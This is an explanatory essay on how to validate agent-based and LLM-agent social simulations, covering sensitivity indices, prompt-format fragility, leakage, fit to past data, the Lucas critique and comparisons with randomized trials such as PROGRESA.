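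| | $r = 0$ | $r = 60$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u = 0.6$ | 60 | 24 | 42 |
| $u = 1$ | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Average | 80 | 32 | 56 |

The four possible gains have a variance of 808. The averages for the two values of $u$ are 42 and 70, which have a variance of 196, so $S_u = 196/808 \approx 0.24$. The averages for $r$ are 80 and 32, with a variance of 576, so $S_r = 576/808 \approx 0.71$. A council that can fund only one study should therefore look at whether landlords would raise rents. The remaining variance, just over 4%, comes from the interaction between $u$ and $r$. Full take-up adds 40 to the average gain if rents stay fixed, but only 16 if they rise.

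The indices depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If the author assumes that landlords raise rents by either 0 or 20, $S_r$ falls to 0.16 and $S_u$ rises to 0.83, and the council would conclude from the same calculation that it should study take-up. If the author leaves landlords out, take-up accounts for all of the variance. So an evaluator should ask where the ranges came from before looking at the indices.

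Real models have far more inputs. CovidSim, the Imperial College London epidemic simulation that informed British policy in March 2020, has 940. *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling et al., 2021) found that the model's output was most sensitive to 19 of them. Testing every combination of those 19 inputs, with only two values for each, would take 524,288 runs, so sensitivity studies like this one have to test a sample of the combinations.

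Uncertainty about the 19 inputs grew by up to 300% in the output, so modest uncertainty about them could make the forecast very uncertain. An evaluator can begin by questioning these 19 inputs instead of all 940. But Edeling and colleagues warn that measuring uncertainty about inputs is not enough, because the model's structure and the scenario it assumes are uncertain too.

### Rewording an agent

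Unlike older models, LLM-agent simulations take as input a text that tells each agent who it is. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) tested how much the form of that text matters. The agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

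The researchers gave every agent the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit, written as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. They ran each condition 30 times in each of four language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents given the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude, 36 for Gemini and 1 for DeepSeek.

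*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from this month, gives exact figures for both changes of format. In GPT-5.2, cooperation fell from 98.2% with the paragraph to 23.0% with the list.

| Change in cooperation between two agents, in percentage points | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
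| Paragraph to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |

In GPT-5.2, at least, the layout seems to be responsible for the difference in cooperation, although the wording changed as well. The list has a separate line with the instruction to stay strategic and competitive, while the paragraph includes "staying competitive" only in passing. But the table has that separate line too, and GPT-5.2 agents given the table cooperated almost as often as those given the paragraph.

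The program may also contribute to differences in cooperation between formats. If it can't parse an agent's reply after one retry, it records a defection, so a format that produced more garbled replies would appear to reduce cooperation. The researchers logged these failures, and an evaluator should compare the failure rates across formats before concluding anything about the agents' choices.

Testing agents only against each other would have missed an equally large effect. In the May experiments, Ye and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 play against a simple program that always cooperates. An agent facing this program gets 3 points a round if it always cooperates and 5 if it always defects. Agents with the table earned 2.00 points a round more than those with the paragraph, the largest gap possible. So the agents with the paragraph must have cooperated practically every time, and those with the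 table must have defected practically every time. When GPT-5.2 agents played each other, however, the two formats gave nearly the same result.

### An artificial social network

In the second experiment, which had no payoffs, a hundred agents spent 15 rounds on a social network where they saw only their neighbours' posts. Each agent had a fixed opinion on whether governments should regulate advanced AI, and could post, repost, reply or do nothing. The researchers measured what share of reposts and replies stayed among agents with similar opinions, and treated a share above half as a sign of an echo chamber.

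With GPT-5.2, the share was 46% on a network that connected like-minded agents only slightly more often than chance, and 54% on one where such connections were somewhat more common. A modest change to the starting network could therefore determine whether a researcher reports an echo chamber. Giving the best-connected positions to different camps changed the strength of the effect, but the share stayed between 69% and 76%.

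Ye and colleagues found in the follow-up that the persona's format mattered here too. When they replaced bullet points with prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but picked the same person to repost or answer only 55.1% of the time. Checking only how often agents posted or replied would have missed this considerable shift in who interacted with whom.

The two papers report different results for some of the other settings. In May, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, and making more agents active in each round had no significant effect. In the follow-up, the number of posts had no significant effect, but the activity level did. The May analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, which makes chance findings more likely, and the two sets of runs may differ in other ways. Whatever the reason for the different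 results, sensitivity tests need to be replicated, like other experiments.

### Matching the audit to the claim

Ye and colleagues propose a checklist called TRAILS, the Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations. It lists eight kinds of change to the design of the simulated system, including changes to the language model, the agents' goals and memory, the rules of interaction, the network and the size of the population. Another five kinds affect only how the program presents the same system to the language model, for example by changing the format, the wording or the order of instructions.

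A result that changes with the simulation's setup can still be useful. Real echo chambers probably do depend on who is connected to whom, so a result that changes with the network may show where a claim holds. But no theory of cooperation predicts that it should depend on bullet points. The audit therefore sorts claims into four groups: robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation and inconclusive. It classifies the claim that GPT-5.2 agents reliably cooperate as sensitive to implementation.

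Ye and colleagues also argue that stronger claims need more thorough audits. Someone using a simulation to generate ideas should at least show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model. A claim about why something happens needs checks on the agents' design, memory, interactions and environment. Claims about what a policy will do need the most checking, because readers may take simulated effects for reliable predictions. A forecast about housing vouchers would belong in this last group.

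The rule is sensible, but it leaves open how much testing is enough, and the number of runs grows quickly. Suppose an auditor tries one alternative for each of the twelve dimensions other than the language model, changing one at a time, with 30 runs in each of four models. That takes 1,560 runs, including the baseline. Testing every combination would take 491,520. Changing one dimension at a time takes far fewer runs, but it can miss interactions such as the one between rents and take-up.

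Whether a result looks stable also depends on which tests the author chooses. Changing the layout of the game's history moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by about 6 points at most, so an author who varied only that could truthfully report a stable result. Ye and colleagues want researchers to register their tests, and what would count as passing, before they see the results. This works less well against an author who can privately run thousands of trials first. An evaluator would do better to choose the rewordings herself, after the author has handed over the program.

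### A false model can pass

More runs make a result more precise, but not more accurate. *Multi-Agent LLM Simulation as Approximate Posterior Inference Demands a Probabilistic Calibration Standard* illustrates this with a stylised population of 25 agents. After 100 rounds, the estimated mix of strategies was within 0.008 of the true mix, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. When the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a language model's choices more random, the estimate settled just as firmly, but 0.057 away from the true mix. A statistical check caught the error, but such checks need test cases with known answers, and no such case exists for a county that has never had vouchers.

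Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, warn that a simulation can be "internally consistent" and still mislead people about the world. The cash-transfer model that wrongly holds rents fixed is a simple example. Its program is easy to verify, and an independent team could rebuild it from a one-page description. Rewording can't affect it, because it contains no language model. A complete ODD description would state that rents don't change, and a reader who knew the local housing market might object, but none of the tests would detect the error.

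## Plausibility and fit to past data

To find out whether a simulation has wrongly left out the landlords, an evaluator has to compare it with something outside the program. The easiest but weakest check is to compare it with her own sense of how people behave.

### Believable agents

LLM agents tend to seem plausible because language models write fluently about what people do. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed how researchers had validated simulations that use such agents. They searched the Scopus database in March 2025, which returned 209 papers, and checked the reference lists of the relevant ones for more. They kept the 35 studies that used a language model to produce the behaviour of several interacting agents and aimed to reproduce human social behaviour.

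In 15 of the 35 papers, the researchers relied entirely on subjective checks, and in 22 papers these were the main checks. Some asked people whether the agents' behaviour was believable, or whether they could tell a simulated Reddit conversation from a real one. Others argued that their results resembled a well-known social pattern, such as the formation of echo chambers. Twelve papers used data from real people as a main check, and four used it as a secondary one. One person classified all the papers, so a few might belong in a different category.

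Believability is weak evidence partly because the judges are unreliable. Untrained readers struggle to tell AI text from human text, so it means little that they can't spot the agents. Some teams used a language model as the judge, which Larooij and Törnberg criticise as circular, since language models tend to rate their own output more highly. Comparisons with real data show that LLM agents write longer and more polite messages than people do. In one simulation of Reddit, early likes and dislikes influenced the agents more than they influence real users, so the simulation would probably overstate the effect of hiding early votes.

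Most of the studies also relied on a single run, probably in part because runs cost money. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a small simulation with 100 agents cost about $5 a run with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025, and $100 with a more capable one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs, or $100,000 with the more capable model (they give half a million, which looks like a mistake).

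Their main complaint is that researchers often validate a model on something other than its purpose. If a simulation is supposed to show how a recommendation algorithm affects a social network, the researchers should check whether its agents share the same things as real users and respond in the same way to what they see. It matters little whether the agents' posts sound natural.

### What PolicySim measures

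Social media companies usually test a new recommendation algorithm on some of their users, so any harm happens to real people. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a simulation meant to let companies test the algorithm on LLM agents first. The researchers further trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on real Twitter posts and actions from 2020, so the agents should resemble Twitter users more closely than agents that are only given a description of a user.

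The researchers then scored how close the agents' posts were in meaning to real ones. PolicySim got 88 out of 100, the same language model without the extra training got 86, and a random baseline got 74, so most of the scale is uninformative. PolicySim correctly predicted whether a user would post, repost or do something else 66% of the time, compared with 61% for the untrained model and 36% for the random baseline. The researchers also used a language model to rate how convincingly the agents behaved. PolicySim got 59 out of 100, while Llama-3-8B, an off-the-shelf model with no Twitter training, got 72.

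To test opinion across the whole network, Huang and colleagues gave the agents ten news items from the weeks around the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. Average support for anti-abortion legislation fell quickly and then gradually rose, "mirroring the expected public opinion trajectory". They take this as validation, but they compare the curve with their own expectations, not with any opinion poll.

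PolicySim's algorithm then learned by trial and error which posts to show to whom. The share of interactions between agents with opposing views rose from 4% to 56%, and the agents' average opinion moved from almost neutral to 0.38 in favour of anti-abortion legislation, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a separate test, the share of misinformed agents was 24% instead of 40%. These effects on simulated users are large, but none of the measurements shows whether real users would change too, because none compares real users before and after a change of algorithm. Text similarity and action accuracy measure statistical realism, which a simulation can have without getting any treatment effect right.

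### The average persona

A simulation's average can match the real average even when almost none of its simulated people resemble a real person. A language model given a short description of a person tends to answer as a typical member of that person's group would, so simulated people with the same description differ too little. Researchers call this the "average persona" problem. Larooij and Törnberg cite studies in which language models produced exaggerated stereotypes when asked to impersonate members of social groups.

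Suppose a town has 100 residents who might take the bus. Half would pay up to $1 for a trip and half would pay up to $3, so the average is $2. When the town cuts the fare from $2.20 to $1.80, ridership doesn't change, because the same 50 people ride at either price. A simulation in which every resident would pay up to $2 exactly matches the average from a survey of the real residents, but it predicts that the cut will raise ridership from zero to 100.

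Comparing the simulation with ridership records would reveal this mistake immediately, since the real buses carried 50 people at the old fare and the simulated ones carried none. Data on what people did are usually a harder test than a survey average or an impression that the simulation is realistic.

### Fitting known data

An author could calibrate the bus model to the ridership records, but a match is weaker evidence the more parameters the author could adjust. Suppose a bus company carried 100,000 passengers in its first year, 110,000 in its second and 130,000 in its third. The best straight line misses all three figures slightly and forecasts about 143,000 for the fourth year. A quadratic curve, which has one more parameter, passes through all three points and forecasts 160,000. The perfect fit is no evidence for the higher forecast, because a quadratic can be made to fit any three yearly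 figures exactly.

Agent-based models can have hundreds of parameters. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges a common criticism that such models have enough parameters to match any pattern in real data.

The usual safeguard is to hold back the data for later years and test the model on them, because a model that only fits chance patterns in the earlier data should predict the later years poorly. Passing this test provides little evidence if the modelers kept revising the model until it passed.

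Volker Grimm and other ecologists advocate a further safeguard, *pattern-oriented modelling*, which requires a model to reproduce several different patterns at once, ideally at different levels, such as the behaviour of individuals and of the system as a whole. For example, a version of Schelling's grid and a model in which banks refuse mortgages to one group could both reproduce a city's map of segregation. In the first, families move out after their neighbours change, while in the second, they try to buy homes elsewhere but are refused mortgages. Records of when families move and how often banks turn them down could distinguish the two models.

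Each pattern can be rough, because the evidence comes from matching several at once. If one in ten wrong models reproduces any given pattern, and the patterns are independent, only one in a thousand reproduces three. Real patterns are rarely independent, so the true figure would be higher. Matching a pattern also proves little if the author added a parameter to fit it. The most persuasive matches are with patterns that the author did not use to build or calibrate the model.

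### Two explanations for the same passengers

Even a model with few parameters and a perfect record on held-out data can be wrong about a policy. Suppose that every time a city ran its buses more often, it also cut fares, and ridership rose by 10 (in thousands of trips a day) each time. Write the change in ridership as

$$\Delta R = a f + b s,$$

where $f$ is 1 if the city cuts fares and 0 if it doesn't, and $s$ is 1 if it increases the frequency of buses and 0 if it doesn't. In every past case both were 1, so the records establish only that $a + b = 10$.

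| Model | $a$ (fares) | $b$ (frequency) | Both changes, as in the past | Fare cut alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fares matter | 10 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Frequency matters | 0 | 10 | +10 | 0 |
| Both matter equally | 5 | 5 | +10 | +5 |

Now the city has money for a fare cut but not for more buses. The three models fit the past equally well but give three different forecasts. Testing them on held-out data doesn't help distinguish them, because each model correctly predicts +10 for every case it hasn't seen. A hundred more cases of the same kind would make the estimate of $a + b$ very precise but provide no information about $a$ alone.

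More detailed data might help tell the two models apart. If the city cut fares everywhere but added buses on only half its routes, the first model predicts growth on all routes and the second predicts it only where there were more buses. Pattern-oriented modelling is most useful for policy in cases like this. But the city may have added buses where it already expected more passengers, and then those routes would have grown faster anyway. To rule that out, the city would have to choose the routes at random.

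Governments often change several policies at once, usually for reasons connected with the outcome. A simulation that reproduces twenty years of a county's housing history may therefore be right about the combined effect of reforms the county always adopted together, but wrong about the effect of the one reform it is now considering.

### People who respond to the new policy

Even if the past contained separate cases of each change, the forecast could still fail, because people may behave differently once a policy becomes permanent. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. Those models summarised how people had behaved under old policies, and that behaviour depended partly on what they expected the government to do.

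The standard example is inflation and unemployment. When prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed their wages, labour becomes cheaper for firms, which hire more people. Suppose the unemployment rate $u$ depends on inflation $\pi$ and expected inflation $\pi^e$, all in per cent:

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e).$$

For decades inflation has varied unpredictably around 2%, so everybody expects 2%. In the records, unemployment ($u$) is 5% when inflation ($\pi$) is 2%, and 4% when inflation is 4%. An economist who knows nothing about expectations finds that $u = 6 - 0.5\,\pi$ fits perfectly, and advises the government to keep inflation at 4% to hold unemployment at 4%. The government does so. After a while workers expect 4% inflation and ask for wages to match. Inflation no longer surprises them, and unemployment returns to 5% instead of staying at 4% as predicted.

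The economist's equation would have passed a test on held-out data from the old period. The landlords in the cash-transfer example might cause the same problem. They may ignore a small payment made to a few tenants for a year, but raise rents when every poor tenant in the county gets one permanently.

Many economists responded by building models from things they thought a policy would not change, such as what people want and what technology allows, and working out behaviour from those. This is an improvement if the assumptions about people's goals and foresight are right, but past data may not be enough to show that they are.

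LLM-agent simulations also have this problem. The author can describe the new policy to the simulated nurse and ask what she would do, but the language model was trained on text written under earlier policies, so its answer is a guess about how a nurse would adapt. Larooij and Törnberg warn that language models can behave erratically in situations very different from those in their training data. An unprecedented policy is likely to create such situations.

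### Results the model has already read

A language model can also fit past data by memorizing it. If its training text included the outcome that the simulation is supposed to predict, the test measures memory, a problem known as *leakage*. Suppose a simulation predicts whether each of ten past policies raised or lowered employment. The language model recalls the results for eight of them from its training text and guesses at random on the other two. On average it gets nine out of ten right, but it would get only half right on new policies.

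Leakage makes the comparison with well-known social patterns particularly doubtful. In one of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, agents responded to an imaginary epidemic by staying at home and quarantining, much as people did during COVID-19. A language model trained on thousands of accounts of the pandemic could produce this behaviour even if it would not respond realistically to a disease that spread differently. Language models are also trained on textbooks that describe echo chambers, and on published results of the economic games that researchers use to test the models.

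PolicySim has the same problem with its abortion news. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in 2024, so its training text very likely included reactions to the 2022 decision. Even a close match with opinion polls from that summer would not have shown that PolicySim could predict opinion.

Researchers can try to disguise past events so that a language model doesn't recognise them. In a simulation of the world wars, one team ran the agents with and without the countries' real names to see whether the results changed. This is worth doing, but a model might still recognise the First World War from its alliances. A more reliable test is to simulate events that happened after the developer finished collecting training data, using agents that can't look up the outcome online. Few policies are recent enough for this test, and some of them become unusable with each new language model because its training data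 covers later events.

### Exchange rates in the 1970s

Older models did not learn from text, but economists had still seen models fit past data and fail afterwards. Major currencies began to float freely in 1973, and within a few years economists had several theories of what moved them. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested three models that explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation. One also included the trade balance. All three had fitted the data reasonably well.

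Meese and Rogoff started with the data up to November 1976, estimated each model and forecast the exchange rate one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Then they added a month of data, estimated everything again and made new forecasts, until they reached June 1981. They measured accuracy by the root mean square error,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(F_i - A_i)^2},$$

where $F_i$ is a forecast, $A_i$ is what happened and $N$ is the number of forecasts. Squaring the errors gives large misses more weight.

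To forecast an exchange rate a year ahead, the economic models require next year's interest rates and incomes. Meese and Rogoff gave the models an advantage by using the actual figures, which no real forecaster would have. They compared the models with a *random walk*, which forecasts that the exchange rate will stay where it is today.

In the main comparison, none of the economic models had a lower error than the random walk at any horizon. Meese and Rogoff then tried many variations, including one that replaced the money supply with price levels. The errors below, in approximate per cent, come from that variation and are for forecasts twelve months ahead.

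| Exchange rate | Random walk | Frenkel–Bilson model | Dornbusch–Frankel model | Hooper–Morton model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Dollar against ten currencies | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

In a few cases, a model did better than the random walk. For the yen against the mark, the Dornbusch–Frankel model had an error of 16.0% at twelve months, compared with 19.4% for the random walk. The paper tests three economic models in many versions, along with several purely statistical ones. Writers on social simulation have described it as a test of 40 published models, 37 of which failed, but it contains no such count.

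Meese and Rogoff could not establish why the models failed. They suggest that the oil shocks and changes in government policy may have altered the underlying relationships, which would be consistent with Lucas's argument, but they also consider other explanations, such as poor measures of expected inflation. A follow-up study, *Was It Real?* (1985), confirmed the main result with a better statistical test, though the models did "somewhat less badly" over a later period. Ince, Molodtsova and Papell list more recent papers in which models based on how central banks set interest rates beat the random walk. By then economists had spent decades trying new models on much the same currencies, so some of that success may be due to selection.

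The models may still have been right about some effects, despite this failure. A rise in American interest rates might strengthen the dollar by as much as a model predicts, while forces outside the model move it by far more in the same year. But after Meese and Rogoff's results, the models' good fit to earlier data was no longer much of a reason to believe them.

### A simulated Austria

Agent-based models of whole economies have done better in a similar test. Poledna and colleagues built a model of Austria with one agent for every person and firm, including 4.7 million economically active people and 4.1 million inactive ones. Firms belong to 62 industries, buy from one another, hire workers, borrow and sometimes go bankrupt. The researchers took most parameter values from official statistics or calculated them from national accounts, to limit how many they could adjust freely. The agents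 follow simple rules and form expectations about growth and inflation by extrapolating from recent figures.

For each forecast, the researchers set the model to reproduce the Austrian economy in a particular quarter, ran it 500 times for up to twelve quarters and averaged the results. They repeated this for 39 starting quarters, from the first quarter of 2010 to the third quarter of 2019. They compared the errors with those of standard statistical models and of a DSGE model, an economic equilibrium model of the type central banks use. They conclude that the agent-based model "can compete" with these models in forecasting output, inflation, household consumption and investment.

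In an earlier working paper, *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model*, Poledna, Miess and Hommes (2020) made the stronger claim that the model could "significantly outperform" the standard ones in the long run. The abstract of the published article doesn't include this claim. Forecasting as well as the standard models is still an achievement, because economists had mostly used agent-based models to reproduce general features of economies, such as booms and crashes. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extends the approach to include housing markets, among other things.

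The 39 starting points make the test look larger than it is, because the twelve-quarter forecasts overlap heavily and a decade contains only about three non-overlapping periods of that length. The researchers also designed the model after nearly all of those quarters had passed, and a few inputs came from data later than the forecast's starting point. Even forecasts that started in 2010, for instance, took the number of inactive people from the 2011 census. Using that figure can hardly have affected the results, but a strict test would use only data available at the time.

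When Poledna and colleagues applied the model to the COVID-19 lockdowns, it forecast that recovery could take several years, which closely matched the forecasts of Austria's main forecasting institutions. But these forecasts may all contain the same mistake, and their agreement doesn't separate the effect of the lockdowns from that of the pandemic.

They also propose using the model to predict the effects of tax and spending policies, but its forecasting record is much less help in judging those predictions. The agent-based model and the DSGE model describe the economy very differently, yet they forecast Austrian output about equally well. They could still predict different effects from a tax cut, as the bus models do for fares. In the agent-based model, households spend a fixed share of their income, about 94% in the calibration for late 2010. They would therefore presumably spend the same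 share of a one-off tax rebate as of a permanent tax cut, while real households might save most of the rebate. A decade of good forecasts for total output would not reveal this difference unless Austria had tried both policies in that time.

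## Comparison with randomized experiments

The Austrian government could find out how households respond to a tax rebate by sending one to some of them and letting a lottery decide which. Only chance would separate the households that get the rebate from those that don't, so the two groups should be alike on average in income, thrift and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Let $\bar Y_T$ be the average outcome in the treatment group, which gets the rebate, and $\bar Y_C$ the average in the control group, which doesn't. The difference

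$$\hat\tau_{\text{trial}} = \bar Y_T - \bar Y_C$$

is then an estimate of the average treatment effect. An evaluator who subtracts it from the effect that a simulation predicted gets an estimate of $e_1 - e_0$, the error in the predicted effect.

It is only an estimate, because chance can still put more of the thrifty households in one group. Suppose a trial tests a payment meant to keep children in school, with 250 children in each group, and about three-quarters of them attend. The standard error of the difference is

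$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{250} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{250}} \approx 0.039,$$

so the usual 95% margin of error is about 7.6 percentage points either way. If this trial finds a gain of 8 points, it can't rule out a simulation that predicted 2 or one that predicted 14. A small trial is an easy test to pass.

### Mexico's school subsidy

In 1997 the Mexican government began to pay poor rural families whose children attended at least 85% of school days. The programme, PROGRESA, paid an average of $55 a month, about a quarter of a family's income. To measure its effects, the government used a lottery to assign 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group.

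In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003), Todd and Wolpin used this trial to test an economic model of family decisions. In the model, a married couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each child goes to school, works for pay or stays at home. They fitted the model to data on families in the control villages, and on families in the other villages before the payments began, so none of them had yet received a subsidy.

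The model could still predict how families would respond to a subsidy, because children's wages differed. Suppose a family has an income of 200, its child could earn 60, and the government offers 20 if the child attends school. The family ends up with 220 if the child goes to school and 260 if the child works. An unsubsidised family with an income of 220, whose child could earn 40, faces the same choice. The behaviour of unsubsidised families with different incomes and wages therefore indicates what subsidised families would do, provided parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of their child's earnings. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago built a model of the same programme without that assumption, but they needed data from subsidised families.

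The trial's estimates of the rise in attendance among girls aged 12 to 15 ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 percentage points, depending on which groups and years one compares. Todd and Wolpin's model predicted a rise of 10.1 points for the girls in the treatment villages. It predicted a similar effect for boys, but the trial's estimates for them were smaller, and most were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

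An evaluator who looked only at attendance under the subsidy would have missed the problem with the boys, since the predicted rate was within one point of the actual one. But the model's attendance rates without the subsidy tended to be a few points too low for this age group, which would exaggerate the subsidy's effect.

The gap between the model's prediction and the trial's result for boys may also come partly from the trial. The comparison included only 262 boys in the treatment villages, so the margin of error must have been wide. Todd and Wolpin also left out families that owned land, and when they included them, the trial's effects were about as large for boys as for girls. We therefore can't easily tell whether the model's prediction for boys was too high or the trial's estimate was too low.

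Other researchers had already studied the programme's effects when Todd and Wolpin wrote, so theirs was not strictly a prediction. It is still much better evidence for the model than a good fit to held-out years, because the families in the data had never received a subsidy and the model got the subsidy's effect on girls about right.

### Language models and survey experiments

Todd and Wolpin tested one model on one programme. Researchers can test a language model on hundreds of experiments, because it can take the materials of almost any experiment as input. The best-known test of this kind appeared in 2024 in a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. *Nature* published a revised version in July 2026 as *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*.

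The published version covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message and others don't, then everyone answers the same questions. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the materials and a profile of an imaginary participant, including age, education, ethnicity and party, and asked how that person would answer. The predicted effect was the average difference between the simulated groups' answers.

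In the working paper, which had slightly more effects and fewer participants than the published version, the correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the actual effects was 0.85. The correlation was also strong in the published version, about as high as for the pooled forecasts of human judges. It stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so leakage can't be the main explanation. According to Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the study, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone.

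Predicted effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size, and GPT-4's were about twice as large as the real ones. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a simulation predicts 2, 4 and 8. The correlation is 1, and anyone who wants the best message will choose correctly. But a council that would pay only for messages that raise support by at least 3 points would wrongly buy the second one too. taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* points out that human forecasters also overestimate effects. If the predicted effects were always double the real ones, users could correct the predictions by halving them.

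A correlation across 70 different experiments can also be high because the model correctly predicts which topics produce large effects. Predicting which of several similar policies will work best is probably harder. GPT-4 also made predictions for 606 effects in 15 megastudies, which test many treatments side by side. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

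Field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life, are closer to what a council needs. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis et al., 2025) reviews the 2024 results and notes low correlations for field experiments and for differences in effect between demographic groups. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports a more encouraging 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, though some of that accuracy would come from memorization if the models' training data included some of the published results.

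### Agents built from interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes agents based on 1,052 real people, rather than the imaginary people whose answers GPT-4 predicted. Simile later commercialised the method. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. To question an agent, the researchers gave a language model the participant's whole transcript and told it to answer as that person would.

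Participants and agents then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The participants answered again two weeks later, and gave the same answer as before 81.25% of the time. The agents matched the participants' first answers 68.85% of the time. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

$$\frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85,$$

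which is the "85%" that often appears in accounts of this work. It means that agents predicted people's answers 85% as well as the people themselves did. It does not mean that 85% of the answers were right, and about three in ten were wrong. Guessing would have produced 27% correct answers. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on the same scale, so the interviews helped considerably.

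To compare treatment effects, Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both the participants and the agents. The same four effects were statistically significant in both groups, and the effect sizes had a correlation of 0.98. However, much of that correlation comes from one experiment, whose effect was 9.45 among people and 12.59 among agents. No other human effect was above 0.90. Without that experiment, the correlation is about 0.75, which is weak evidence from only four experiments. In a later version of the paper, none of the human effects is above 0.90, so the 9.45 was probably on a different scale. The agents' effect sizes were also often far from the human ones. In one experiment, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations among people and 2.97 among agents.

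*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a more critical paper, compares real people with agents modelled on them, called digital twins. It does so in a series of preregistered studies, including one on ways to discourage the sharing of misinformation. The researchers gave the language model either a full profile of each person, a summary, a few demographic facts or no information. They report five systematic distortions, including stereotyping and overly rational choices.

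Park and colleagues later reproduced one of these distortions. An agent given only demographic facts about a person was closer to a generic respondent than to the individual it was meant to copy. Its survey answers matched that person's 61% of the time, and matched those of an agent given no information about anyone 75% of the time. When the agents also had the person's interview and survey answers, they matched the person 73% of the time and the no-information agent 64% of the time.

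### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Developers rarely have a trial to check simulated people against, so they usually compare the simulated answers with real people's answers. This makes sense only if simulations with more realistic answers also tend to predict effects better. Li and Ji (2026) tested whether they do in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*.

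A small example shows why the two can come apart. Two people in a control group rate a carbon tax at 20 and 80 out of 100. Two similar people first read an argument for it and give 24 and 84, so the true effect is 4. Here are three simulations of these four people:

| Simulation | Control answers | Answers after the argument | Average individual error | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 50 | 54, 54 | 30 | 4 |
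| B | 50, 50 | 64, 64 | 30 | 14 |
| C | 25, 75 | 35, 85 | 5.5 | 10 |

Simulation A predicts the effect exactly, although its simulated people resemble no real person. Simulation B has the same individual error but predicts more than three times the actual effect. Simulation C is by far the most realistic of the three, but the effect it predicts is two and a half times too large. Individual errors mostly reflect the differences between people, which are much larger than the change a message causes.

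Li and Ji used an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. It randomly assigned each participant to a control group or to one of 11 short interventions about climate change, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to a future generation. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, which meant doing a task to have up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji converted all three measures to a scale of 0 to 100.

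Li and Ji simulated every participant with three language models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model received the participant's age, country, education, politics and possessions, among other things, plus the text of the intervention if the participant was in a treatment group. For comparison, Li and Ji also used ordinary regression and a variant called LASSO, two standard statistical methods that learn from real responses.

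| | Average individual error, in points | Average error in the treatment effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Two regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models' individual errors were on average only 7% larger than those of the regressions, but their errors on treatment effects were more than twice as large. The regressions had an advantage because they had learned from human answers. Still, an evaluator who saw only the individual errors would not have known that the models did so much worse on treatment effects. Evaluators should also check how well a forecast of zero effect would have done, since short messages seldom change people's answers by nine points.

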